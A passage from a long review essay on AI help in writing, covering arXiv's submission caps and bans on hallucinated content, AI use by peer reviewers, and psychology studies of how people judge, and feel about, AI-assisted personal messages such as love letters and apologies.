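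He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose AI use because they don't know the rules, are unsure what counts as use, or fear that referees will think less of them. The fear is reasonable, since admissions officers marked down essays they merely suspected of AI use. Authors who don't disclose also run little risk, because detectors provide only weak evidence about a polished paragraph, and an editor could seldom prove that an author had failed to declare AI use.

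### arXiv's limits

Preprint servers screen submissions less thoroughly than journals do. At arXiv, volunteer moderators check whether each submission is of scholarly interest. The server permits AI use if authors declare it, but it has tightened its rules four times since October 2025.

arXiv began with computer science, announcing in *Attention Authors* (2025) that authors could post a review article, which surveys other people's research, or a position paper, which argues for an opinion, in that category only after it had passed peer review at a journal or conference. arXiv cited a rise in LLM-written papers of these kinds but gave no figures in the announcement.

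Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into reviews (including position papers) and other papers. They then estimated the machine-written share of each group with two existing tools, the Pangram detector and a word-based method from Liang's group. The word-based method was unreliable for reviews. It classed 13 percent of reviews from 2020 to 2022 as machine-written, before ChatGPT could have been the cause, compared with 2 percent of other papers, so Elazar and Antoniak corrected the later estimates for this error.

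After the correction, 21.4 percent of computer science reviews from 2023 to 2025 were machine-written, compared with 14.0 percent of other papers. So arXiv was right that reviews were more often machine-written, but there are far fewer of them. If 100 of every 1,000 papers were reviews, about 21 machine-written papers would be reviews and 126 would not. Elazar and Antoniak found about the same ratio, nearly six to one, in the real data. A rule against reviews that haven't been peer-reviewed therefore doesn't affect most machine-written papers.

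arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers affects some subjects much more than others. These papers made up 49 percent of those under Computers and Society, which covers topics such as education and safety, and 2 percent of those under Computer Vision. In arXiv's defence, a moderator can recognise a review article at a glance but not a machine-written paper, so a blunt rule about reviews may have been the only kind that saved any time. The same Pangram detector found a wider gap in 2025 alone, flagging 43 percent of reviews and 23 percent of other papers.

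Since January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough for new authors to submit to arXiv, and they now need an endorsement from an established author. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contained clear proof of unchecked machine output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

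This is probably the fairest of the measures, since it punishes something that an honest author can easily avoid and a moderator can prove. But it catches only careless authors. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it on such a scale. Their doubt is well founded, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that most invented references were getting past the moderators.

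### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv went further and limited everyone, in every field, to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, on arXiv's blog, that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, so moderators had to restrain only the few who went far above it, but AI has removed that limit. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

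Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time, so other people's papers wait for days or weeks. Gault (2026), who quoted him for the news site 404 Media, also reported that arXiv complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and authors who split one study into several articles.

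Nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once. A rejected paper counts toward the cap of two, but a paper that its author withdraws before publication does not. The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns.

Prachee Avasthi, who has long promoted preprints, objected the next day. Avasthi (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had organised it from a list of grievances and that the two had then argued over the draft. Avasthi asks why everyone should be limited if a small group causes the trouble. The post argues that a dishonest business that sells papers can rotate its submitters, while the cap will affect a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting the chapters of a thesis, or anyone facing a conference deadline. Avasthi also objects to the idea that a preprint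 should be polished and complete, since preprint servers were meant to let scientists decide for themselves what was worth sharing. Avasthi proposes instead that machines do more of the checking and that papers linking to their data, code and version history get faster treatment.

Mark Hahnel sees the same pressure at Figshare, a repository for research data and papers, and he also doesn't treat volume as the problem. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (2026), he argues that an overloaded system does not show that more publishing is bad, and asks who will do the checking if everyone can publish, which seems the right question. The cap partly answers it by rationing checkers' time evenly. Avasthi's version would ration that time by evidence, which is fairer but requires tools that arXiv says it has yet to build.

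The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026), who is more sympathetic to the cap, expected large collaborations to get round it by having different members submit. The first month's figures don't show much of an effect. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and daily submissions rose by only about 1 percent, compared with the roughly 3 percent a month needed to double in two years. Growth may have slowed a little, but one month is too short to tell.

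The biology and medicine servers have so far chosen differently. openRxiv, which runs both, says in *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (20 October 2026) that they have not had the flood that other archives report. It sets no general cap, though it reserves the right to limit some authors. Authors must be verifiable people who belong to an organisation that openRxiv can contact about misconduct, which would presumably exclude independent scholars. Those who use AI must "shape, review, stand behind" the work and contribute to its interpretation. Staff may further examine and decline a paper that has many invented references or a discussion written entirely by AI. Screening tools inform the decision but do not make it, and authors can appeal.

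This is close to what Hurshman and colleagues ask of Jones. It depends on the author's part in the work, which is what matters but is much harder to establish than the number of papers someone has submitted. Holzwarth and colleagues found the most signs of LLM help in discussion sections, so openRxiv's staff will often have to decide whether a heavily assisted discussion still contains the author's own interpretation. A server with fewer submissions can do that, but arXiv may not be able to with 40,000 a month.

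### Referees who hand over the judgement

Editors ask for referee reports to get the referee's expert judgement, so machine help is harder to defend in a report than in a paper, where an LLM can reword the authors' own findings.

Using LLMs in peer review is nonetheless common. A 2024 estimate put the share of LLM-written sentences in computer science reviews at 7 to 17 percent. In a Wiley survey of nearly 5,000 researchers, cited in the blog post *Is it a crime to use AI for peer review?*, 19 percent said they had tried LLMs to make reviewing faster and easier. Neither figure shows how many referees let an LLM judge the paper, because the survey did not separate polishing a review from generating one, and an estimate of LLM-written sentences cannot make that distinction.

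Philosophers have also begun to complain about referees using AI. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* describes an American doctoral student whose paper was rejected by a well-known journal. One referee recommended rejection, and the other wrote a detailed, friendly report suggesting revisions. The student later showed the second report to someone who thought it sounded like AI. Detectors also flagged it, which is some evidence but not proof. "If I wanted feedback from an LLM I would just ask it", the student wrote, instead of waiting months for a journal to send it.

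In Times Higher Education's *My paper was probably reviewed by AI*, another author, who is also an editor, describes becoming suspicious of a reviewer's report full of keyword-driven summaries, unsupported assertions and contradictions. The author had an LLM write a sample review, found the two strikingly similar, and took the matter to the editor-in-chief.

Publishers agree that the referee is responsible, but their rules about AI tools differ. Oxford University Press forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to a generative AI tool, to protect copyright and confidentiality. Elsevier forbids them to use AI for the scientific assessment. It also forbids them to run their finished report through AI to improve the English, because the report may contain confidential information. Taylor & Francis allows them to use AI to improve the language. Springer Nature's policy, as quoted on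 Daily Nous, is that "the key question is not whether AI is used, but how".

Confidentiality is a limited argument against referees using AI, since a model that runs on the referee's own computer sends the manuscript nowhere. The philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out in a comment on the Daily Nous article that confidentiality is a separate question from AI. The better argument is that the editor wanted the referee's own judgement. A referee who passed the manuscript to a graduate student and signed the student's report would be deceiving the editor, even if the student did an excellent job.

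Some commenters thought this made refereeing sound nobler than it is. Mike Gregory wrote that most referees are overworked and unpaid, and that many barely read the paper. Jessie Ewesmont replied that anyone without the time can decline. Someone commenting as R. R. Urmason argued that referees should use the most reliable way of finding errors that the journal allows, which will sometimes be a person with an LLM. Others answered that chatbots had given them poor comments on their own drafts. One had tried Claude Opus 4.6, which missed the draft's main weakness and called the paper nearly publishable. Models have improved since, so that objection will not last. It also doesn't answer Urmason's main point, which concerned a referee who reads the paper and uses the program as a second check.

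Weatherson's reply to Urmason does not depend on how good the models are. Some reports would be better with AI, just as some drivers could safely exceed the speed limit, but a journal has to choose one rule for everybody. If it permits AI as a second check, enough referees may go from checking to copying that reports get worse on average. Urmason answered that a lazy referee would have written a poor report anyway, so an unenforceable ban restrains only conscientious referees. Which of them is right depends on how many referees would start copying, and nobody seems to have measured that.

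The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026), a guest post on a blog about academic publishing, calls for COPE and others to replace the conflicting rules with shared ones. Referees would disclose their use of AI without being penalised for it, their agreements with journals would make them fully responsible for their reports, and the rules would state which tasks AI may support. Journals already offer authors much the same terms. These may work less well for referees, who are usually anonymous and so don't risk the public embarrassment that a careless author does. Only the editor can hold them to account, and many editors are short of referees.

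## How do people judge a personal message once they know a machine helped write it?

Journals can require authors to declare machine help, but friends and spouses have no such rule. The recipient of a personal message may learn about the help from an admission, by accident, or never. To study how people react when they know, psychologists mostly run vignette experiments, in which participants read about an imagined situation and judge the people in it. Typically everyone reads the same message, and the researchers vary only what they say about how the sender produced it, so any difference in the judgements must come from that information.

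### Love letters and computer code

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, tested the widest range of tasks. They ran six studies with a total of 3,935 British participants and preregistered each one, recording their plans before collecting data. Participants judged people who gave a task to a program such as ChatGPT. The tasks ranged from practical ones, such as writing computer code, a dinner recipe or a daily schedule, to personal ones, such as writing a love letter or a marriage proposal. Planning a city tour for a friend fell in between.

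In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins reports that participants were harshest about using AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw people who did so as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the writing was good. They also thought less of the work itself. Participants were far less critical of using AI for practical tasks.

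In one of the studies, according to Gonzales in *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, participants judged an imagined person who used AI only for ideas and feedback, did not copy its text, and was open about all of this. They still rated the person as less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who wrote a love letter, vows or an apology unaided. Having good reasons for using AI did not remove the penalty either, according to the University of Kent's summary of the project. For code and recipes, the same open and limited use did not lower ratings of warmth or moral character, although participants still thought that less effort had gone into the work.

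The result for recipes suggests that people don't object only to the saved effort, since they would then have judged the recipe's author harshly too. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people also treat effort as a sign of authenticity and care. Someone who puts less effort into a love letter seems to have written something less their own, and to care less about it. A daily schedule doesn't have to show that anybody cares, so its author can save time without being judged much more harshly.

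### Help from another person

If recipients care about effort, they should also object to help from another person. Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei tested this in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023). They drew partly on equity theory, which holds that people are happiest in a relationship when what each side puts in matches what it gets out. A friend who seems to put in less effort should therefore leave the other person less satisfied and less certain about the friendship.

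The 208 participants imagined that they had a good friend of many years called Taylor, and that they were suffering from burnout, quarrelling with a colleague or about to have a birthday. Each typed a short message telling Taylor about it. The researchers then described Taylor's reply to all of them as "thoughtful" and said that Taylor had written the first draft. Some participants learned that an AI system had helped revise it to get the tone right, others that a member of an online writing community had helped, and the rest that Taylor had made all the changes alone.

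ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* reports that participants who learned of the AI help found their friend Taylor's conduct less appropriate. They also rated Taylor lower on meeting "my needs as a close friend" and were less certain that Taylor liked them as a close friend. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) lists no significant difference between AI help and help from the writing community in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness. Liu's summary was that "people don't think a friend should use any third party".

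Each group had only about 70 people, which may be too few to detect whether AI help is somewhat worse than human help. The evidence that effort is the cause is also indirect. Participants who thought Taylor had made less effort were less satisfied with the friendship, but the same people gave both ratings, and someone annoyed with Taylor may have rated both lower.

*The illusion of empathy* reports a similar result from a different design. Participants rated how authentic a message was, learned its source, and rated it again. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the source was an AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was a stranger, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when it was a friend. Each group had only 40 people, but the drops were very large. In both cases, the message lost its connection with someone close to the reader. Neither experiment shows how people would react if Taylor had asked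 a mutual friend for help.

### How much help is too much

Taylor wrote the first draft, so among friends even help with the tone can count against the sender. Colleagues may tolerate a little more. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three vignette studies of apologies after a conflict at work. Participants found the apology less genuine, and were less willing to forgive, when the person had chosen to use AI tools. Admitting this did not help. But when the person used only one of the three tools available, participants found the apology no less authentic.

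Glikson and Asscher think that limited use keeps the final wording closer to what the person meant. Participants may instead have noticed the restraint, since someone who could have used three tools and used only one has shown a wish to write most of the apology personally. If so, they would judge the same amount of help more harshly if no other help had been available. The two explanations also lead to different advice for someone who needs a translation program to apologise at all. A faithful translation does no harm under the first explanation, because it stays close to what the person meant, but it may look like the easy option under the second.

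The study seems to conflict with the results for love letters and vows, where people reacted badly even to limited, open use of a program. The type of relationship may explain the difference. An apology to a colleague has a practical purpose, since the two have to keep working together, and clear wording helps. People probably expect vows to be in the speaker's own words, even if those words are clumsy.

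### A weaker signal or a black mark

All these experiments used messages that make the sender look good, for which two explanations predict the same result. Machine help could itself be evidence that the sender is cold or calculating, or it could make the message weaker evidence of warmth, leaving the recipient less sure. Khadpe and colleagues separated the two by adding messages that make the sender look bad, such as boasts. If machine help counts against the sender, people should think even less of someone who used it to boast. If it weakens the evidence, the sender should seem less cold than someone who boasted without it.

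In their first study, 119 American participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John, then having people at a community meeting harshly criticise the plan. In one version, the criticism fell on changes John had suggested, and he sent an apology: "I honestly thought they'd help, but I guess I messed up." In the other, it fell on the participant's suggestions, and John sent a message of blame: "I trusted your suggestions, and now I'm worried." Half the participants saw an extra line under the message, "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had written every message, including those shown without the line.

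Participants then rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate the signal-validity score, the measure of diagnosticity described earlier. A score of 0.5 means that a message is no evidence either way, and scores can also fall below that. The psychologists who devised the measure applied it to acts such as stealing money from a roommate's wallet. If someone rates the likelihood of an honest person doing that at 1 and of a dishonest person doing it at 6, the score for honesty is 1/7, or 0.14, so the theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. In the same way, a low score for warmth means that a message is good evidence of a cold sender.

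With the AI line, the apology's average score was 0.50 instead of 0.75, and the blame's was 0.50 instead of 0.39. On average, participants no longer treated either message as evidence about John's character. The drop for the apology was far too large to be chance, but the change for the blame was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), with only about 30 people in each group. The AI line clearly affected the two messages differently, but that would also be true if it had harmed apologies and had no effect on blame. The first study therefore firmly supports only the half of the theory about apologies.

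The second study, with 280 new participants, tested the other half more directly. The researchers added two messages for a version in which the meeting praised the plan. John thanks the participant in one and takes the credit in the other. This time participants rated John on eight traits, such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly, and the researchers combined the ratings into a warmth score from 1 to 7.

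| John's message | Warmth without AI label | Warmth with AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The label made John seem considerably less warm when he said thanks or sorry. When he boasted or blamed, he seemed if anything slightly warmer, though neither increase was statistically significant. Groups of about 35 people are too small to show that the label had no effect on boasts and blame. But a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads rules out a drop of more than about 0.4 points for either, which is far less than the drop for thanks and apologies. The label therefore did not carry the same penalty for every kind of message.

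The participants' explanations fit this too. The researchers asked the 139 people who had seen the label why John might have used AI, and sorted the answers into 145 reasons. The most common was that John needed help finding the right words (73), followed by the delicate subject (30), lack of time (22) and laziness (11). Only nine were that John had little regard for the recipient. Most people seem to have thought that John had the feeling but lacked the words, so the message was a poor guide to how strongly he felt.

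Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever a message would otherwise have shown about its sender. Without labels, John's average score was 5.71 for the two kind messages and 4.08 for the two unkind ones, a gap of 1.63 points. With labels, the gap was 0.49 points, about 70 percent smaller.

The label may also have slightly lowered participants' opinion of John, besides weakening the message as evidence about him. If it only weakened the evidence, ratings should move back towards what participants thought of John before reading the message. That opinion was presumably fairly warm, because the scenario described him as a friend with whom they had a strong bond. Yet his ratings for the labelled boast and blame stayed at 4.31 and 4.22, not far above the middle of the scale. Averaged over all four messages, the label lowered John's warmth rating by about 0.4 points. Whether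 this is a penalty depends on participants' starting opinion, which the experiment did not measure because no group rated John without reading a message.

The label did lower ratings of John's competence. On average, ratings of how capable and intelligent he was fell from 4.70 to 4.09, with no clear difference between the four kinds of message. Someone who has a chatbot write a complaint may therefore seem less competent but no colder.

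The dampening of unkind messages also agrees with earlier research on conversations. Two of the researchers behind the smart-reply experiments described below had found that when a conversation went wrong, recipients who knew AI was involved blamed the other person less. They called the AI a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Recipients may well also give the AI some of the credit for a kind message.

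### Evidence that seems to point the other way

A few studies have found no penalty for AI help, or even an advantage. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, asked 26 volunteers, mostly university students of science and technology, to rate 18 short everyday text messages, such as gossip, requests for recommendations and suggestions to meet. Some messages carried a note that AI had assisted, some a note that it had not, and some no note. Participants scored each from 0 to 10 for tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed the intended meaning. The differences in ratings between these conditions were not statistically significant.

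The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Messages labelled as AI-assisted scored lower than those labelled as unaided on all three questions, by 0.06 points for tone, 0.33 for clarity and 0.29 for meaning, and Diamond accepts that a larger sample might confirm a real effect. Participants also rated the messages rather than the people who sent them, and Khadpe and colleagues point out that the two judgements often differ. Most of the messages were casual, so nobody needed them to prove affection or regret. If practical tasks attracted little criticism in the British studies, an AI-assisted request for a film recommendation should attract little too.

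Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) offer stronger evidence in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, because their participants talked to each other. They paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. Some participants could use Google's smart replies, and their partners did not know whether they could. Smart replies made up about 14 percent of all messages, and conversations where they were available had 10 percent more messages a minute.

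The researchers used the lottery that had decided who got smart replies to estimate the effect of using them. Comparing people who used many with people who used few could mislead, since friendlier people might use more. The lottery could affect a partner's opinion only through the messages, so differences between the groups reveal the effect of using the suggestions. With this method, which economists call an instrumental variable, they found that people felt closer to partners who actually used more smart replies and saw them as more cooperative.

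Yet the more smart replies participants *thought* their partner had used, the less cooperative and more domineering they found that partner, regardless of actual use. Participants guessed poorly. The correlation between believed and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained only about 5 percent of the variation in their guesses. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the cause may run the other way, with people concluding that a program was answering because they found their partner cold or odd.

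A second experiment, with 291 pairs, suggests why real use helped. Conversations were more negative when the researchers offered only gloomy suggestions than when they offered cheerful ones, but the difference nearly vanished when they left the suggested messages out of the analysis. Google's suggestions tend to be cheerful, so people who used them probably came across as more pleasant. Similarly, in a randomised trial described in *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, people who received AI suggestions while replying to someone in need of emotional support expressed more empathy than those without them.

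These findings are compatible with the vignette experiments, despite appearances, because the two measured different effects. In the vignettes, the wording stayed the same, and readers judged the sender more harshly when they knew a machine had helped. Hohenstein's live conversations tested what happens when the machine changes the wording without the partner knowing, and there the sender was judged more favorably. The same person could therefore benefit from better sentences and still be judged worse if the help were discovered. How the two effects balance in a friendship is unclear, because Hohenstein's pairs were strangers exchanging a few ready-made phrases about politics.

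The most direct evidence against the idea that machine help suggests a lack of effort comes from interviews. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, spoke to 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. Most said they would see a partner's or relative's use of AI as a sign of effort. Cindy, a student, thought a man who consulted AI was "putting a great deal of effort into understanding and maintaining our relationship". Kelly almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her, because her mother was trying so hard to get closer. A minority disagreed. Maggie, a teacher, called such help "perfunctory", and Phoebe felt the other person would be taking a shortcut.

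Kelly's mother, unlike Taylor, used the program to work out what to do, not to write a text. The interviewees made the same distinction and generally disliked letting AI write or polish messages to people close to them. They also knew from experience that using a chatbot to work through a quarrel takes time and thought. The interviews therefore support the idea that effort matters, and show that AI use can be evidence of effort when the recipient knows how the sender used it. Khadpe and colleagues similarly propose testing tools that would show a recipient how long the sender had struggled over a message, which a label alone does not do.

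Wan and Hwang's interviewees all used AI for this purpose, so they had reason to think well of others who did. The love-letter study also makes the hopeful conclusion less certain, because even the user in its most favorable case, who had asked only for ideas and feedback, came across as less warm. But participants in that study read about a stranger, whereas Kelly could consider her mother's question to the chatbot along with everything else she knew about her mother.

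### From imagined friends to real ones

In a vignette study, researchers can keep the message the same and randomly choose which participants are told that a machine helped write it. They can then be confident that this information changed the judgement. It is much harder to infer how large the change would be in a real relationship.

Real recipients know far more about the sender. Participants knew only John's name and two sentences of background, so they had almost nothing except the message to judge him by. A sister has decades of evidence, so by the logic of diagnosticity one assisted thank-you note should hardly change her opinion. Some messages carry much more weight. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit about feeling deeply hurt after discovering that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. People usually make vows to a spouse only once, so despite the couple's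 years of affection, she had no other vows to judge him by.

The experiments also measure opinions at a single moment, so they may not distinguish a brief hurt from one that ends a friendship. Khadpe and colleagues say that their design could not test whether people would respond differently to a sender who had used AI. Glikson and Asscher came closer by asking about forgiveness, but people who say they would forgive less may behave differently once they have to work alongside the sender.

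People don't end condolence letters with a line about AI assistance, so a participant who sees such a label will naturally assume that it matters. Khadpe's label also left it unclear whether John had admitted the help or the messaging app had added the line, and people may judge senders differently if they disclose the help themselves. Labels make participants certain that AI was used, whereas recipients outside the laboratory mostly suspect nothing, as Zhu and Molnar found, or cannot confirm their suspicion. Dating apps may be an exception, since six in ten users believe they have read a message written by AI, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026). The measured penalties therefore apply to senders who admit using AI or get caught, and these are probably a minority.

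Keeping the wording constant also removes the main reason for seeking help. Someone who struggles to write might send a better apology with a program than without one, or might otherwise send nothing. Participants compared an assisted message with the same message written unaided, which such a person may never have been able to write. Recipients might well prefer an assisted apology to silence, but these experiments do not test that.

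In the larger vignette studies where participants' location is known, nearly all were American or British. Khadpe and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may place a different value on expressing themselves without help. Wan and Hwang's interviewees were mostly Chinese and mostly favourable, but they were also all users, so we can't tell from their answers whether culture made the difference.

Attitudes may also change as AI writing tools become common. In the Airbnb experiment mentioned earlier, people distrusted AI-written profiles only when they saw them mixed with human-written ones. When they believed AI had written all the profiles, they trusted them as much as when they believed people had. Diamond suggests that AI may now be common enough to have the same effect in everyday life. However, Diamond's participants also saw both kinds side by side, so the Airbnb result would predict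 that they distrust the AI-written ones.

The unease is much older than chatbots. Collins points to George Bernard Shaw's 1890s play *Candida*, in which a character jokes about a device that could produce love letters without effort, then questions whether they would mean anything. If everyone used AI help, no sender would look worse than others, but recipients would learn less from a kind message, even one the sender wrote alone. Khadpe and colleagues fear that people would then have to express ever more warmth for the same effect.

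## What does the person who hands over the writing lose?

Most people who receive a machine-written message never find out, so senders seldom face the harsh judgements that participants made in the vignette experiments. But senders know what they did, and Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, summarise five experiments on how they feel about it, the subject of their paper *AI Ghostwriting Remorse*. Hundreds of participants imagined using generative AI to write an emotional message to someone they loved, such as an email of appreciation, a birthday card or a love letter. In every scenario they felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves.

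The researchers attribute the guilt to what they call a source-credit discrepancy, a gap between who appears to have written a message and who really wrote it. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass explains that guilt differs from shame because it doesn't depend only on how others might see the sender. The sender feels guilty for breaking their own standard by misleading someone who trusts them.

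The comparison conditions mostly support this explanation. Participants who imagined buying a greeting card with a printed verse felt no guilt. They had not written the words either, but everyone knows that the sender of a printed card didn't write the verse. Participants who imagined a friend secretly writing the message felt just as guilty as those who imagined using AI, so the guilt does not seem to come from using a machine. Saving effort does not seem to be enough to cause guilt either, since buying a card takes very little effort. Guilt also shrank when the message was never delivered, as expected if it comes from deceiving the recipient.

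In her doctoral dissertation, *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, Hass (2026) reports that guilt was stronger when the message was for someone close than for someone distant. Dishonesty alone would not explain this difference, because an acquaintance who receives a machine-written birthday message is just as wrong about its author as a best friend would be. Senders probably also feel that they owe a close friend some personal effort and have withheld it.

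Hass told TechRadar that admitting the help would probably reduce the guilt, because the recipient would no longer have a false impression, but that a hurt reaction could make the guilt worse. These are her predictions, not findings that she and her colleagues report.

### Imagined and remembered guilt

The experiments are good evidence that people think having a chatbot write a personal message is something to feel guilty about, but weaker evidence that real senders feel remorse. People who would never use a chatbot for a love letter can easily imagine feeling bad about it, while those who do use one may mind less. Asking participants about guilt may also suggest the idea to them. But the experiments could also understate guilt, because an imagined friend never writes back to say how much the letter meant to her, and a real sender may feel worst on getting that reply.

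Some people report guilt after real use of AI, at least in education. A student quoted in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) said "I feel like I am not being truthful when I use it". High-school students in research covered by *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) worried about fairness, being judged and misrepresenting their skills. But schoolwork has rules and grades, so a student may feel guilty about gaining an unfair advantage, which is hardly a concern when writing a birthday card.

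The summary by Givi and colleagues does not say how large the guilt effect was. The best measure of guilt over real work comes from Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*. In three studies, 651 American and British adults who used AI at least twice a week recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated how each had felt. The works ranged from writing to visual art and crafts. The 250 British participants in the second study gave these average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

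| What participants rated | Work made alone | Work made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| How much of their love it contains | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Positive feelings | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Shame | 1.40 | 1.66 |

Guilt was significantly higher for work made with AI, but still very low. On this scale, 1 means "very slightly or not at all" and 4 means "moderately", so few of these people can have felt anything like remorse. Their feeling that the work expressed who they were fell by much more than their guilt rose. The low guilt scores do not contradict the experiments by Hass and her colleagues. They would expect the most guilt over messages to loved ones, and most of these works were presumably not of that kind.

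People tend to value things they have worked hard on, so the difference might reflect lower effort. Carson and colleagues tested this by controlling statistically for the effort each work had taken. The gaps in authenticity, love and positive feelings remained, but the gaps in the quality of the work and in intrinsic motivation (making something for its own sake) disappeared. In a further analysis, the loss of love accounted for 0.51 points of the 1.25-point gap in authenticity, and the loss of effort for 0.16.

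It is less clear that AI caused the loss of love. In the third study, the researchers tried to change how much love participants saw in their unaided work by prompting half to think about the passion they had put into it and half about the routine parts. The prompts made no significant difference to love or authenticity, so the study could not show that one affects the other. Participants also chose when to use AI, and someone who writes a poem alone and makes a flyer with a chatbot probably cared more about the poem from the start.

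In the second study, how central AI was to a work explained less than 2 percent of the variation in how authentic its maker felt. Carson and colleagues take this to mean that any amount of AI use reduces authenticity, but the same weak relationship would also appear if people mostly used AI for work that mattered less to them.

People may put only their own name on a text even when they feel it is not fully theirs. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, discuss earlier research on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers did not feel complete ownership of AI-generated text but were reluctant to publicly declare AI a co-author.

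### Finding the words and thinking about the person

Someone writing a condolence letter to a woman whose father has died has to think about what he meant to her, what she will find hard this month, and which story about him she may never have heard. The writer also has to put those thoughts into sentences. A writer can hand over only the sentences, for example by typing out a page of memories and asking a program to help arrange them. Someone who types "write a condolence note to a colleague whose father died" skips most of both the thinking and the writing.

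People often work out what they want to say while looking for a way to say it, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Still, the distinction helps explain what a writer might lose. Psychologists have long used gratitude letters to improve people's mood. In a 2003 experiment, people felt better after writing such a letter, but also after just thinking about someone they were grateful to. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking about the person, which doesn't require writing.

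Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared help with wording to help with thinking in *Supporting Without Taking Over*. They had 401 people write either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Half used a program that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", for example, it offered "thank you for always being there for me", which would suit almost any recipient. The other half used a program that supplied no wording but asked questions when they had been inactive for 20 seconds, such as how a friendship had changed their experience of a hobby.

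Writers who received questions credited themselves with more ownership of the text, relative to the AI, than those who received suggested wording. They were also more likely to say that the help had made them think more deeply (12 percent against 2). Those who received wording found their program easier to use, and their positive feelings increased more. One of them complained of having a thought in mind and "then boom, I am reading what it is writing". Within this group, people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control, but their gains in well-being were no different.

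Both groups reported more gratitude and life satisfaction afterwards, but also more negative feelings. Bui and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the programs increased or reduced the benefit. Participants also didn't hand over the writing. Everyone had to spend at least 15 minutes on it, and letter writers accepted on average only 12 percent of the suggestions. The experiment shows that people can feel better after writing with light help, but it did not test what happens when someone gets a finished letter in ten seconds.

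Strangers in distress need the writer's attention at least as much as friends do. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool for volunteers who reply to depressed or suicidal people in online mental health communities. It could draft a reply from scratch or suggest changes to one the volunteer had written. Fifteen people tried it on real posts in a copy of Reddit and then talked about the experience.

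Their sense of ownership depended more on who had started and directed the writing than on how much of the text the AI had supplied. One participant called the work "about a 50-50 effort" and felt surest of being the author when writing first and then asking for improvements. Another, who had mostly edited the program's drafts, felt like its proofreader and wanted to reverse the order. A third would not trust the tool with a sincere message, saying "it just feels like I'm cheating the system, not really helping someone". Hass similarly tells her students to make their own honest attempt first and then consider whether AI can sharpen it.

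A young woman who usually read these communities without posting was afraid of saying the wrong thing to someone in crisis. She said that having a draft to start from made her more confident and left her with more energy to reply. But she also worried that the tool "almost detaches someone" from the other person's feelings, since a volunteer who can generate a reply no longer has to ask how they would want to be treated. She would use it for anonymous strangers but not for people she knew. Hass and her colleagues found the same distinction in when their participants felt guilty.

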